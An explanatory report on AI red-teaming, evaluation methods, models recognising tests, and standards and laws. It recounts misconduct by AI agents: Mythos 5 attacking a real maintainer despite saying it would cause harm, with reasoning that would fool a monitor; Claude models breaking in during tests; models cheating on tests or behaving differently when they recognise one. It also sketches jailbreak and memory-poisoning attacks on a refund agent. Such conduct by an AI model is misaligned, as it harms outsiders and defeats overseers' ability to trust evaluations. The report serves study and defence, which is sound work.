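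For red-teaming to reveal a harm, the harm must also be visible in an output or an action. A fraudulent refund appears in the payment records, but the difference between supporting a suicidal person and encouraging them can be subtle. In an Ofcom study of hate speech detection software, one popular tool misclassified 87 per cent of the real hate speech in a test set. A red team that used this tool to assess outputs would have recorded most of the hate speech it provoked as harmless. Human reviewers make mistakes too, and one interviewee told Ofcom that they often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours.

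Even a clear finding achieves little unless someone can act on it. In 2023 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, retested chatbots from OpenAI and Google after both companies had reportedly strengthened their safeguards. Five months after the announcements, the chatbots were still producing false stories at the same rate. The shop can act more easily on findings about its refunds, because its own programmers can change the refund program without waiting for the model's maker.

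### Ofcom's examination of red-teaming

Ofcom's staff interviewed experts, talked to companies and took part in red-teaming exercises. In their fictional example, a company runs a social media service used mainly by children and plans to add a chatbot that produces text and images. The company wants to know whether the chatbot will produce material that promotes eating disorders.

In Ofcom's hypothetical example, the service brings in a specialist in eating disorders and agrees on a definition of the harm. The team then invents several users, including a child who comes across eating disorder material while reading about exercise or celebrities, and a child who already has an eating disorder and searches for the material using code words. Testers write prompts by hand, and a language model turns them into 10,000 variations. Classifiers sort the chatbot's replies. The chatbot produces distressing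 images more readily than distressing text, and role play is especially effective at eliciting harmful content. The service adds filters for both problems and delays the launch until they work.

Ofcom estimates that this would take 12 people a total of 143 working days:

| Phase | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Assembling the team | 10 |
| Setting objectives and scope | 12 |
| Developing scenarios | 21 |
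| Running the attacks | 55 |
| Analysing the results | 30 |
| Writing the report | 15 |

At an assumed £400 a day, the exercise would cost about £57,000, excluding computing power and repairs. More than 60 per cent of the work is preparation, analysis and writing. A weakness of the plan is that the eating disorder specialist works on every phase except the attacks. Someone who knows the illness could notice that a reply was half-way to being dangerous and suggest what to try next.

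Red-teaming exercises vary widely in size. Meta used 350 people to red-team Llama 2. OpenAI had 50 experts test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, reportedly at about $100 an hour, for a total of between $50,000 and $200,000.

Ofcom sees two main strengths in red-teaming. A small company can run a small exercise, and testers can update their attacks when, for example, self-harm communities adopt new code words. Ofcom also lists weaknesses, including that long audio and video outputs are hard to review and that exercises using different attacks are hard to compare. It also doubts that testers can match criminals who spend hours on one conversation.

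Later evidence has weakened two of these objections. Gray Swan's competitions compare many models under the same rules, and automated attackers can now keep trying for longer than most criminals would. Unreliable judges are still a problem. FAR.AI's judge missed almost a quarter of harmful answers in 2026.

The paper ends with ten practices for companies that use red-teaming:

1. Define the harm clearly, with examples.
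2. Choose measures of success and a threshold for calling a model unsafe.
3. Recruit testers with varied backgrounds and expertise.
4. Repeat the exercise after major changes.
5. Match the resources to the risk.
6. Document the methods and share the results widely.
7. Set aside time and money for repairs.
8. Be prepared to cancel a release or restrict it to trusted users.
9. Use other methods of evaluation too, and talk to users.
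10. Keep up with research.

Ofcom offered these as good practice, not as formal guidance. The seventh and eighth may be the hardest to follow. Experts told Ofcom that some companies skip repairs because they are eager to release a product. One said that companies are less likely to fix a flaw that appears only after more than 20 exchanges, since ordinary users rarely go on that long. That reasoning is risky for a children's chatbot, because a lonely or ill child may well talk to it for hours.

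### What other methods measure

Benchmarks are better than red-teaming for comparing models and tracking trends. If the shop wants to know whether this year's model refuses more fraudulent requests than last year's, it should send both models the same requests. A red team can then check whether any improvement holds when an attacker changes tactics.

A controlled study can measure how much a model helps someone do a harmful task, as AISI did with instructions for recovering a virus. Ideally, researchers randomly assign participants to get the model or only the internet. In AISI's study, the odds of success were 4.7 times as high with AI, so if 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, about 34 per cent of the AI group would have. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because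 their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

Auditors examine the organisation by reading records of decisions, interviewing staff and checking who has the power to stop a launch. In *Organization Matters*, one contractor's boss hinted that the defenders needed to win. No record of attacks and replies would have revealed that, but an auditor who spoke to the testers privately might have found out.

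Monitoring shows what happens in real use. Ofcom describes user reports, surveys and spot checks (random samples of live replies). Each has gaps. Users can report only the harm they notice, a customer who has cheated will not report it, and spot checks can easily miss rare harms.

Searching all the records avoids the sampling problem but can still miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test records and found the three break-ins by Claude models that it disclosed in July. The search had overlooked some tests with internet access, which staff discovered in August while gathering records for METR, and they found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second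 search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

| Question | Best method | What red-teaming contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Can a determined attacker get past the safeguards? | Red-teaming | The main evidence |
| Which model is safer on known problems, and is it improving? | Benchmark | New test items, and a check that good scores survive adaptive attacks |
| Does the model help a novice do something harmful? | Controlled study with and without the model | Evidence of which answers an attacker could get |
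| Will the company notice a warning and act on it? | Audit of the organisation | A staged violation, to see who responds |
| How often does harm occur, and to whom? | Monitoring of real use | Examples of what to search for in the records |
| Does the system treat similar people differently? | Statistical comparison of many cases | Ideas about which differences to test |
| Does long use harm people? | Studies that follow users over time | Long trial conversations that suggest what to study |
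| Will the model misbehave without an attacker? | Realistic simulations and review of real use | Situations that tempt the model to misbehave |

### Harms that an attack cannot show

Ofcom's fictional red team would catch a chatbot that praised starvation, but it might approve one that gave a child plausible tips about calories every day for a year, because each reply looks acceptable on its own. A tester who plays the child for a week can collect the replies but cannot show how a real child's health would change. To measure that, the service would need to follow real users, for instance by introducing the chatbot in some regions before others and comparing children's wellbeing between them.

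Larger social effects are even harder for a judge to score, because no single output is the failure. Bengio and colleagues include effects on jobs and human autonomy among the risks of AI. For example, thousands of companies might stop hiring trainees, or millions of people might get out of the habit of checking what they read.

Unequal treatment can also be impossible to see in any one case. Suppose the shop's agent approves 80 per cent of valid claims in fluent English and 74 per cent of equally valid claims in poor English. Out of 20 claims of each kind, it would approve about 16 in fluent English and 15 in poor English, which is too small a difference to notice. The shop would need about 770 claims of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

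Real complaints from people who make mistakes in English and people who don't are hard to compare, because the two groups may complain about different things. Testers can avoid this by sending the same complaint in two versions, with and without mistakes. Like red-teaming, this method uses invented inputs, but testers still have to count many results to reach a conclusion.

Some harm comes from correct answers. If the agent tells a customer that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday afternoon, it has done its job, even if the customer's flatmate reads the message and steals the parcel. An accurate explanation of how ransomware spreads can help a hospital protect itself or help someone attack it, and the judge sees the same text either way. A controlled study can measure how much the explanation helps people, and monitoring may reveal that one account has asked about a particular hospital's backups,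 but neither can show for certain what someone intends.

A company can easily forget a risk that produces no attack success rate. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to keep track of important risks even if they cannot yet measure them. The shop should therefore list unfair refusals as a risk before it has the 770 claims.

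### Models that recognise tests

A further difficulty with any test of a model's behaviour is that the model may recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of chats and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family.

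These figures probably overstate how often a model would notice a test while working on a task, because the researchers asked it directly. But the method also assumes that models answer honestly, and a model could hide its ability by deliberately giving wrong answers.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, strengthened or weakened the internal signals that models produce when they recognise a test. With the signal weakened, the open-weight model Qwen3 carried out 42 per cent of harmful tasks in realistic scenarios, up from 20 per cent. With the signal strengthened, another open-weight model, QwQ, carried out 56 per cent, up from 36 per cent. It may have treated the scenario as an exercise in which compliance would do no harm.

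*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Changing these signals may have other effects too, so these experiments do not prove that the models had behaved better only because they recognised the tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

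AISI's inquiry into its July incident shows that red-teaming results can be hard to interpret, and that asking a model what it considers harmful is a poor substitute for watching what it does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent reads when it resumes a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the software maintainer was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

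The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Three newer Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1 per cent or fewer. However, the newer models also suspected far more often that the challenge was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not establish how much of the fall came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

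GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent of runs its output correctly stated that its tools were returning invented results. The 32 per cent could be too high, because a model may behave worse when it believes nothing is real than it would on the real internet. A low rate could also be misleading, since a model may behave better than usual if it believes it is undergoing an alignment test.

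### Misuse, abilities and tendencies

Test recognition is less of a problem for conclusions about misuse. If a red team gets instructions for a weapon, an attacker who sent the same prompt would probably get them too, even if the model thought the prompt was a test. A refusal is weaker evidence, because the model might refuse an obvious test question but answer a more natural one. Skilled red-teamers reduce this problem by writing as attackers would.

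UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes between testing what a model can do and testing whether it will misbehave when it has the opportunity. To find out whether an agent would disable its monitoring, for example, testers have to create a convincing scenario in which it could. If the agent recognises the scenario as a test and behaves well, they learn little about what it would do if it believed nobody was checking.

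Tests of ability fall in between. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* compares the model to an exam candidate, whose ability an exam can normally measure only if they do their best. A model might deliberately do badly or cheat. AISI has caught models searching the internet for solutions and probing the test software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which suggests that cheating depends partly on the details of training. If testers have ruled out cheating, a working attack still proves that the model has the ability.

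*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model's responses mentioned the testing too often for the results to be reliable.

### How evaluators respond

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a plausible task matters more than a realistic setting. Giving the agent a task that a shop employee might assign would therefore help more than perfectly copying the shop's website.

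*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes having a new model respond to a representative sample of real past conversations before its release. This removes most of the clues that would let the model recognise a test. Testers need a large enough sample and a reliable way to spot misbehaviour. But past conversations contain few examples of very rare harms and none of uses that nobody has tried, so red teams still have to devise tests for both.

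Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. OpenAI found that o3 and later models reasoned more about the test itself during training to make them more capable, so the problem is unlikely to go away by itself. However, written reasoning may not reveal that a model has recognised a test. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a Mythos model has changed its behaviour in response to a test without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Testers with access to the model's internal values can weaken the signals linked to recognising a test, as in the experiment on Qwen3, but most outside evaluators of commercial models lack that access.

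Li and colleagues want evaluators to report each test's results together with how recognisable it is as a test. Readers could then give less weight to good behaviour in a test that the model almost always recognises.

Bad behaviour deserves attention even when the model describes the situation as simulated. In July, Mythos 5 repeatedly called a real maintainer part of the exercise, partly because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure. They also warn that such false reasoning can mislead monitoring. In a separate Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's explanation made the attack look legitimate.

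## Technical standards and published guides

The online shop's red team had to decide how to describe an attacker, how often to repeat an attack and what to record about each finding. Another team could have chosen differently, which would make their results hard to compare. Standards and guides are meant to reduce such differences. Some prescribe a process (who does what, and in which order). Others prescribe test content, such as which attacks to try, or a result that the system has to achieve. None of the documents below is binding by itself, but a law or contract can require a company to follow one.

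### From proposal to publication

The most formal effort comes from ISO and the IEC, two international standards organisations whose members represent countries. A joint committee called SC 42 writes their documents on AI. Each project goes through numbered stages:

- Proposal (10): the committee's members vote on whether to start the project.
- Preparatory (20): a working group of experts writes a draft.
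- Committee (30): the national members comment on the draft until they broadly agree.
- Enquiry and approval (40 and 50): national members from outside the committee can also vote.
- Publication (60).

Two more digits show progress within a stage. In ISO's *International harmonized stage codes*, 00 means registration, 20 means the start of the main work, 60 means its completion, and 98 means the committee has abandoned the project. A project at 20.00 has won its first vote and entered the drafting stage.

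A technical specification requires less formal agreement than a full international standard. It can skip the enquiry and approval stages and needs a two-thirds majority in the committee. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that are still changing, and the committee has to review each one within three years.

The last steps before publication can be quick. Members voted on the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) between 9 June and 4 August 2025, and the 34-page document came out on 3 November.

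### The red-teaming document

Part 7 of the same series, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, deals with red-teaming. According to its scope, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will apply to every type of AI system and cover planning an exercise, carrying it out, and documenting and reporting the findings. It will also define terms, help teams identify risks and routes of attack, and recommend how to fit red-teaming into a system's life cycle.

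The committee registered the project at stage 20.00 on 15 April 2025. In August 2026, the German standards body DIN still listed the ISO/IEC document as an "approved work item", the label for a project at the start of drafting. Part 2 came out almost five months after its final vote began. At that pace, Part 7 could not be published before early 2027.

Until then, companies can plan only around the scope. For example, it includes procedures for reporting findings but leaves open what a report has to contain and whether there will be a standard template.

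The scope also describes the document as "guidance". ISO documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and guidance consists of recommendations. If the final text contains only recommendations, an auditor will have no requirements to check a company against, and the company could ignore a recommendation and still truthfully claim to have used the document.

### Red-teaming as a kind of software testing

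Part 7 will align its methods "as appropriate" with ISO/IEC 29119, a series of software testing standards. SC 7, the software engineering committee responsible for that series, shares the working group for Part 7. Majumdar and colleagues favour this approach. They cite the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which treats AI red-teaming as one part of testing and evaluation and wants AI testing to build on established software practice.

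ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2, the part on test processes, divides testing into eight processes. Each has a counterpart in the shop's exercise:

| Process in 29119-2 | What the shop's red team does |
|---|---|
| Organisational test process | Sets company rules, such as a full exercise after every change of model |
| Test strategy and planning | Writes the threat model, risk scenarios and stopping rule |
| Test design and implementation | Writes attack scenarios and makes the doctored photo |
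| Test environment and data management | Sets up a copy of the agent with invented customers |
| Test execution | Sends the photo 60 times |
| Test incident reporting | Writes up the finding |
| Test monitoring and control | Follows progress, changes the plan or stops the tests |
| Test completion | Closes the test accounts, saves the records and reports to management |

A company that already tests its software this way can log jailbreaks with its other bugs, and the same staff can make sure they get fixed. Another part of the series, 29119-3, has templates for test plans and reports that a red team could adapt.

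Some aspects of red-teaming fit less well. An ordinary software test usually has an expected result, such as any refund above £150 going to a member of staff. A red-teamer may not know what to look for until the agent does something odd. The 29119 series allows exploratory testing, in which testers design tests as they go, but a form that records only "pass" or "fail" would still be misleading about a photo that produces a refund in 9 of 60 runs. It is also harder for a red team to know when to stop, because it can always think of another attack, whereas software testers can finish their list of planned tests.

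Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to consider long-term effects, such as changes in users' behaviour or in people's jobs. A process built around running tests and reporting incidents has no obvious place for these effects.

### The documents on general testing and text generators

Part 2 covers the testing of AI systems in general, while Part 7 covers testing with an adversary in mind. According to ISO/IEC, Part 2 matches the processes in 29119-2 to the stages of an AI system's life and explains which testing techniques and measures to use. If the shop had a program that forecast demand for umbrellas, Part 2 would help it check the forecasts, even though nobody is trying to make them fail.

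ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is about systems that take a written prompt and answer in writing. Its scope covers assessing their quality, including their safety, with red-teaming among the methods, and interpreting the results. It includes requirements as well as guidance, so an auditor may be able to check whether a company complies. But the shop's agent reads photos and issues refunds, so the doctored photo would arguably fall outside Part 8, though not outside Part 7.

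Singapore proposed Part 8 and promoted it in April 2026 while hosting an SC 42 meeting of more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts. EnterpriseSG's government press release, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), calls Part 8 the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. However, it is a technical specification, and ISO lists it at stage 20.00, like Part 7. DIN dates the start of the ISO/IEC project to 12 September 2025, seven months before the announcement.

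EnterpriseSG expects standard methods for benchmarking and red-teaming to make results easier to reproduce and compare. This is simpler to achieve for benchmarks, because two teams can send a model the same 500 questions. Two red teams that adapt to the model's replies will soon be running different tests, even if they start with the same instructions. Part 8 also builds on Part 7, whose text can still change.

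### What to test and how to measure it

Many other documents draw on voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) lists 12 risks and about 200 actions for managing them, and companies choose the actions that suit them. For red-teaming, it recommends using testers with varied backgrounds who know the setting where people will use the system, and analysing the findings further before using them to make decisions. It describes exercises by the public, by experts, by both together, and by people working together with AI systems, but it does not prescribe particular attacks.

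NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) comes closer to specifying what to test. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by when the attack happens. For example, if the shop trained its own model on product reviews, someone could post fake reviews to influence what the model learns. A forged courier email would be an attack on the finished agent. The shop could use the classification to find kinds of attack its scenarios leave out, but it would still have to judge which of them attackers are likely to try.

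NIST has also drafted guidance on benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments on it until 31 March 2026. The draft became a main source for the first best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The network, previously called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

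NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. It does not cover red-teaming, tests of agents, measurements of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results. It is still useful to a red team that measures anything automatically.

One of its main recommendations is to keep the test items used for adjusting a method separate from those used for the final result. It advises evaluators to experiment freely on two to five items, adjust their prompts and settings on about 70 to 80 per cent of the items, and keep the rest unseen until the end. The shop could test its automatic judge the same way. With 200 replies labelled by staff, it could look closely at 4, use 150 to improve the judge's instructions and measure the judge's errors on the other 46. If the shop measured the errors on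 the 150 replies it had used to improve the instructions, the judge would look more accurate than it is.

NAAIMES also asks evaluators to keep both the judge's and the model's records, and to note which company supplied the model. The same model can perform differently on different suppliers' computers, for example because one supplier has compressed it to save money. If the shop moves its agent to a cheaper supplier, the photo trick might succeed more or less often, even though the model has the same name.

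Members of the network have written separately about some of the questions it left open. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute wants evaluators to be open about their methods but withhold details of jailbreaks that others could misuse. France's institute advises those with little time or money to work out first which decision the results will inform, then start with light tests. The network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

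The shop would struggle to find an existing benchmark for its own refund rules. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a NIST draft from August 2026 that may help more. The draft sets out a four-stage method, the "TEVV-Athlon", for organisations that want to combine several tests into their own assessment. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

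### OWASP's guide and manual

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit whose volunteers write free guides to software security, has twice tried to explain in detail how to attack a system, which neither NIST nor the network does. Its first attempt, the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (OWASP, 2025), covers threat modelling and strategy and has a checklist for each phase of testing. Testers start with the model alone, then move on to the filters and instructions around it, the wider system, and the system's behaviour in use. Resilient Cyber reports that the guide recommends testing from the point of view of the people affected as well as the attacker's.

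The second document is more practical. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, covers models, applications and agents in eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases when a draft was open for comment in July:

1. Planning: agree on the aims, the team and the rules.
2. Reconnaissance: find out how the system works and what defends it. The way a system refuses requests may reveal which model it uses.
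3. Attack surface mapping: list every point where someone could reach or influence the system, and match known attacks to these points.
4. Exploitation: carry out the attacks.
5. Persistence: see whether an attack can outlast the conversation, for instance by corrupting an agent's memory, and whether it can lead to actions the system should not take.
6. Impact assessment: establish what data got out, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is.
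7. Reporting: calculate the success rates and the judge's errors so that others can repeat the work.
8. Remediation: give the defenders a way to detect each successful attack, and add it to the tests that run after every change.

The order resembles that of the Japanese government's 15 steps, but more of the Japanese steps cover management approval and repair plans. The manual's fifth phase matters most for agents. An attacker has to start again in each conversation with a chatbot that has no memory, but an agent with a memory may keep following a planted instruction for months.

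Companies that sell AI security helped to write the manual. Their involvement brings in people who attack AI systems for a living, but it also lets the companies promote their own techniques. NeuralTrust, for example, says the appendix features a jailbreak it developed. OWASP's web page *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* offers criteria for choosing a company or tool, which buyers could use to question sellers' claims.

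### Requirements and a pass mark

A company can follow a guide without having to satisfy anyone else, but if a standard sets requirements, customers can ask for proof that the company meets them. The committee on securing AI at ETSI, a European standards organisation, wrote *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). The standard's 13 principles cover secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life.

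The ninth principle covers security testing. Woolslayer explains that systems must be tested before release, and that the organisation operating a system is expected to test it again before deployment. The shop therefore could not rely only on its model supplier's tests. The standard also encourages using independent testers who understand AI. It requires testing but sets no maximum attack success rate. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system conforms.

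EN 304 223 began as a technical specification. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that national standards organisations then reviewed it and voted to approve it as a European Standard. They had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards. The deadline applied only to these organisations, so companies can ignore the standard unless a law or contract mentions it. To encourage the standard's use elsewhere, ETSI has compared its requirements with American, Singaporean and EU rules and guidelines. The standard covers only security, so an agent that unfairly refused customers who write poor English could still meet it.

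Few documents set a result that safeguards must achieve in testing. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare. FAR.AI published a proposed pass mark, its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, in July 2026 with the results of its jailbreak tests.

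A model meets the Minimal Standard if no attack in a fixed collection of known or easily found attacks reliably gets it to give usable help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can meet the standard with defences that several companies have already publicly described and deployed. A failure therefore shows that a company has left out protection its rivals use, while a pass is less informative because the collection covers only some attacks and harms. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could make the standard a condition for buying AI systems.

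The wording leaves room for dispute over what counts as "readily discoverable". The collection allows more than 100 million combinations, and FAR.AI's random search tried 1,000 of them on each model. If one combination in 1,000 worked, such a search would miss them all about 37 per cent of the time. FAR.AI reduces this problem by also trying attacks that an expert has put together. But it leaves attacks that adapt to their target for later versions, so a model can pass and still be vulnerable to one. FAR.AI wrote the standard, ran the tests and published the ranking itself, whereas representatives of several countries have to agree on an ISO/IEC document.

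The documents also differ in how much of a system's life they cover:

| Document | Status | Stages covered | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Draft | Whole life | Process |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Published | Whole life | Process and testing techniques |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Draft | Not specified in its scope | Methods of assessment and interpretation |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Published | Whole life | Process, as a choice of actions |
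| NIST's attack taxonomy | Published | Training and use | Test content, as types of attack |
| NIST's benchmark guidance | Draft as of March 2026 | Trained models | Process |
| NAAIMES document | Published | Trained models | Process |
| OWASP's guide | Published | Design to operation | Process, with checklists |
| OWASP's manual | Published | Working systems | Process and types of attack |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published | Design to disposal | Security requirements |
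| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | Published | Released models | A result, with attacks to test for it |

### Two documents and one refund agent

If the shop hired one team to follow OWASP's manual and another to apply FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, the first team would start by asking what could go wrong there, and so would look for undeserved refunds and leaked addresses. It would probably find the doctored photo while listing the ways into the system, because customers' photos are one of them.

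In the fifth phase, it would try something the shop's original exercise left out. Suppose the agent keeps a short note about each customer so they don't have to repeat themselves. A tester asks it to remember that a manager has approved all their future refunds. A week later, the tester opens a new conversation and complains about a missing parcel. If the agent relies on the note, the tester no longer needs a photo for a refund, so a filter that checks photos will not help. The team would then give the fraud staff a way to search the notes for the word "refund".

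The second team would ask the model for help with nerve agents or malicious software, using the same combinations of personas, ciphers and other tricks as for any other model. It would not test refunds. It would count only universal jailbreaks, which work on more than 75 per cent of the requests in one field. Some of these attacks rewrite the model's standing instructions or insert false earlier messages. The shop's customers cannot do either, so a model that fails the standard might be harder to jailbreak through the shop's chat window than when rented directly.

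The two teams could easily reach opposite conclusions. An agent built on a model that passes the Minimal Standard may still pay out for the photo, because the refund program has not changed. If the shop repairs that program but rents a weaker model, the first team may find nothing wrong with the refunds while the second gets the agent to write ransomware. The shop can fix its refund program itself, but to stop the ransomware it would have to add filters, wait for the model's maker to fix the problem or rent a different model. It would therefore do best to check the Minimal Standard results before choosing a model and use OWASP's manual after building the agent.

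## What laws and governments require

The main laws on testing AI models apply to the companies that make the most capable ones, so the online shop, which rents its model, has no duties under them. But suppose the company that makes that model is about to release a successor, and a week before the launch its red team finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with biological weapons. Where the company does business determines whether it had to look for the jailbreak, whom it has to tell and whether it may still launch.

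Governments use four kinds of rule:

- A duty to red-team requires adversarial testing, whatever else the developer does.
- A duty to assess risk lets the developer choose the method.
- A duty to disclose makes the developer tell the public or a regulator what it did and found.
- Under voluntary government testing, officials test a model if its developer agrees.

| Measure | Kind of rule | Who tests, and when | Who sees the results | What follows from a bad result |
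|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Duty to red-team | The developer, especially before release | The Commission, if it asks | The developer has to reduce the risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Duty to assess risk, for companies that sign | The developer throughout, and outsiders before and after release | The EU's AI Office | No release until the developer judges the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Duty to disclose | The developer, by its own methods, before release and during internal use | The public and the state | The developer has to follow its own published plan |
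| US framework of August 2026 | Voluntary government testing | The government, before release, for hacking only | The government | The developer decides, unless the government uses other powers |
| Testing by the UK's AISI | Voluntary government testing | The institute, often before release | The institute and the developer | The developer decides |

### Europe's duty to red-team

The most direct duty is in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires developers of general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce systemic risks. A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm in the EU, for instance to public health or security, that comes from the abilities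 of the most advanced models. These duties apply from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. But in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

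Article 55 sets no minimum number of testers, attempts or hours. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, says that developers should evaluate a model particularly before its first release, and that the testers may be staff or outsiders. The article refers to standardised protocols, but the international specification for red-teaming is still a draft. A developer that spent a day trying jailbreaks from a public forum would have done some adversarial testing, and the Commission would have to argue that the testing fell short of the state of the art.

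In the example, the developer has to document the biological jailbreak and reduce the risk, but Article 55 sets no limit on how much risk may remain. It covers only systemic risks, so a red team could satisfy it without finding that a doctored photo gets an £80 refund.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Under *Article 55*, a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

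The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists red-teaming as an example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. A company that signs the Code still has the duty in Article 55. It would also struggle to follow the chapter without attacking its model, because evaluations have to include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and safeguards have to be robust enough against jailbreaks and against further training meant to remove the safeguards.

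Signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points they choose during development. They do a full risk assessment before release and update it when something, such as a new tool or a serious incident, seriously weakens their case that the risk is acceptable. If a signatory plans the change itself, it has to finish the updated assessment before customers get the changed model.

The Code also requires tests by independent outsiders, whereas the Act lets developers rely on their own staff. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

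After release, signatories have to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories choose the evaluators but have to publish the criteria they use. They may not take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. Participants in Anthropic's bounty for biological jailbreaks, by contrast, need permission to publish.

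The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives a report with the relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If the developer also shows how it scored them, the samples could expose an unreliable judge. A judge that gets one answer in five wrong has a 67 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in five samples. For a judge that gets one in 50 wrong, the chance is about 10 per cent, but the AI Office can ask for more samples.

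The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may send it up to 15 working days later if it first sends an interim version explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. The AI Office might therefore not read about the biological jailbreak until launch day. It would still have time to act if the model stays on the company's computers, but not if anyone can download it.

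Signatories may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise they have to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, and they have to improve its safeguards and assess it again. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the same jailbreak might stop one company's launch and not another's.

### The Commission's powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Under the Act it can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also ask a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

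The Act lets the Commission request that a company withdraw a model. A company that refused would face a fine, and the model might stay online in the meantime. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could not keep a model off the European market and could only impose fines, which understates the Commission's power to request withdrawal.

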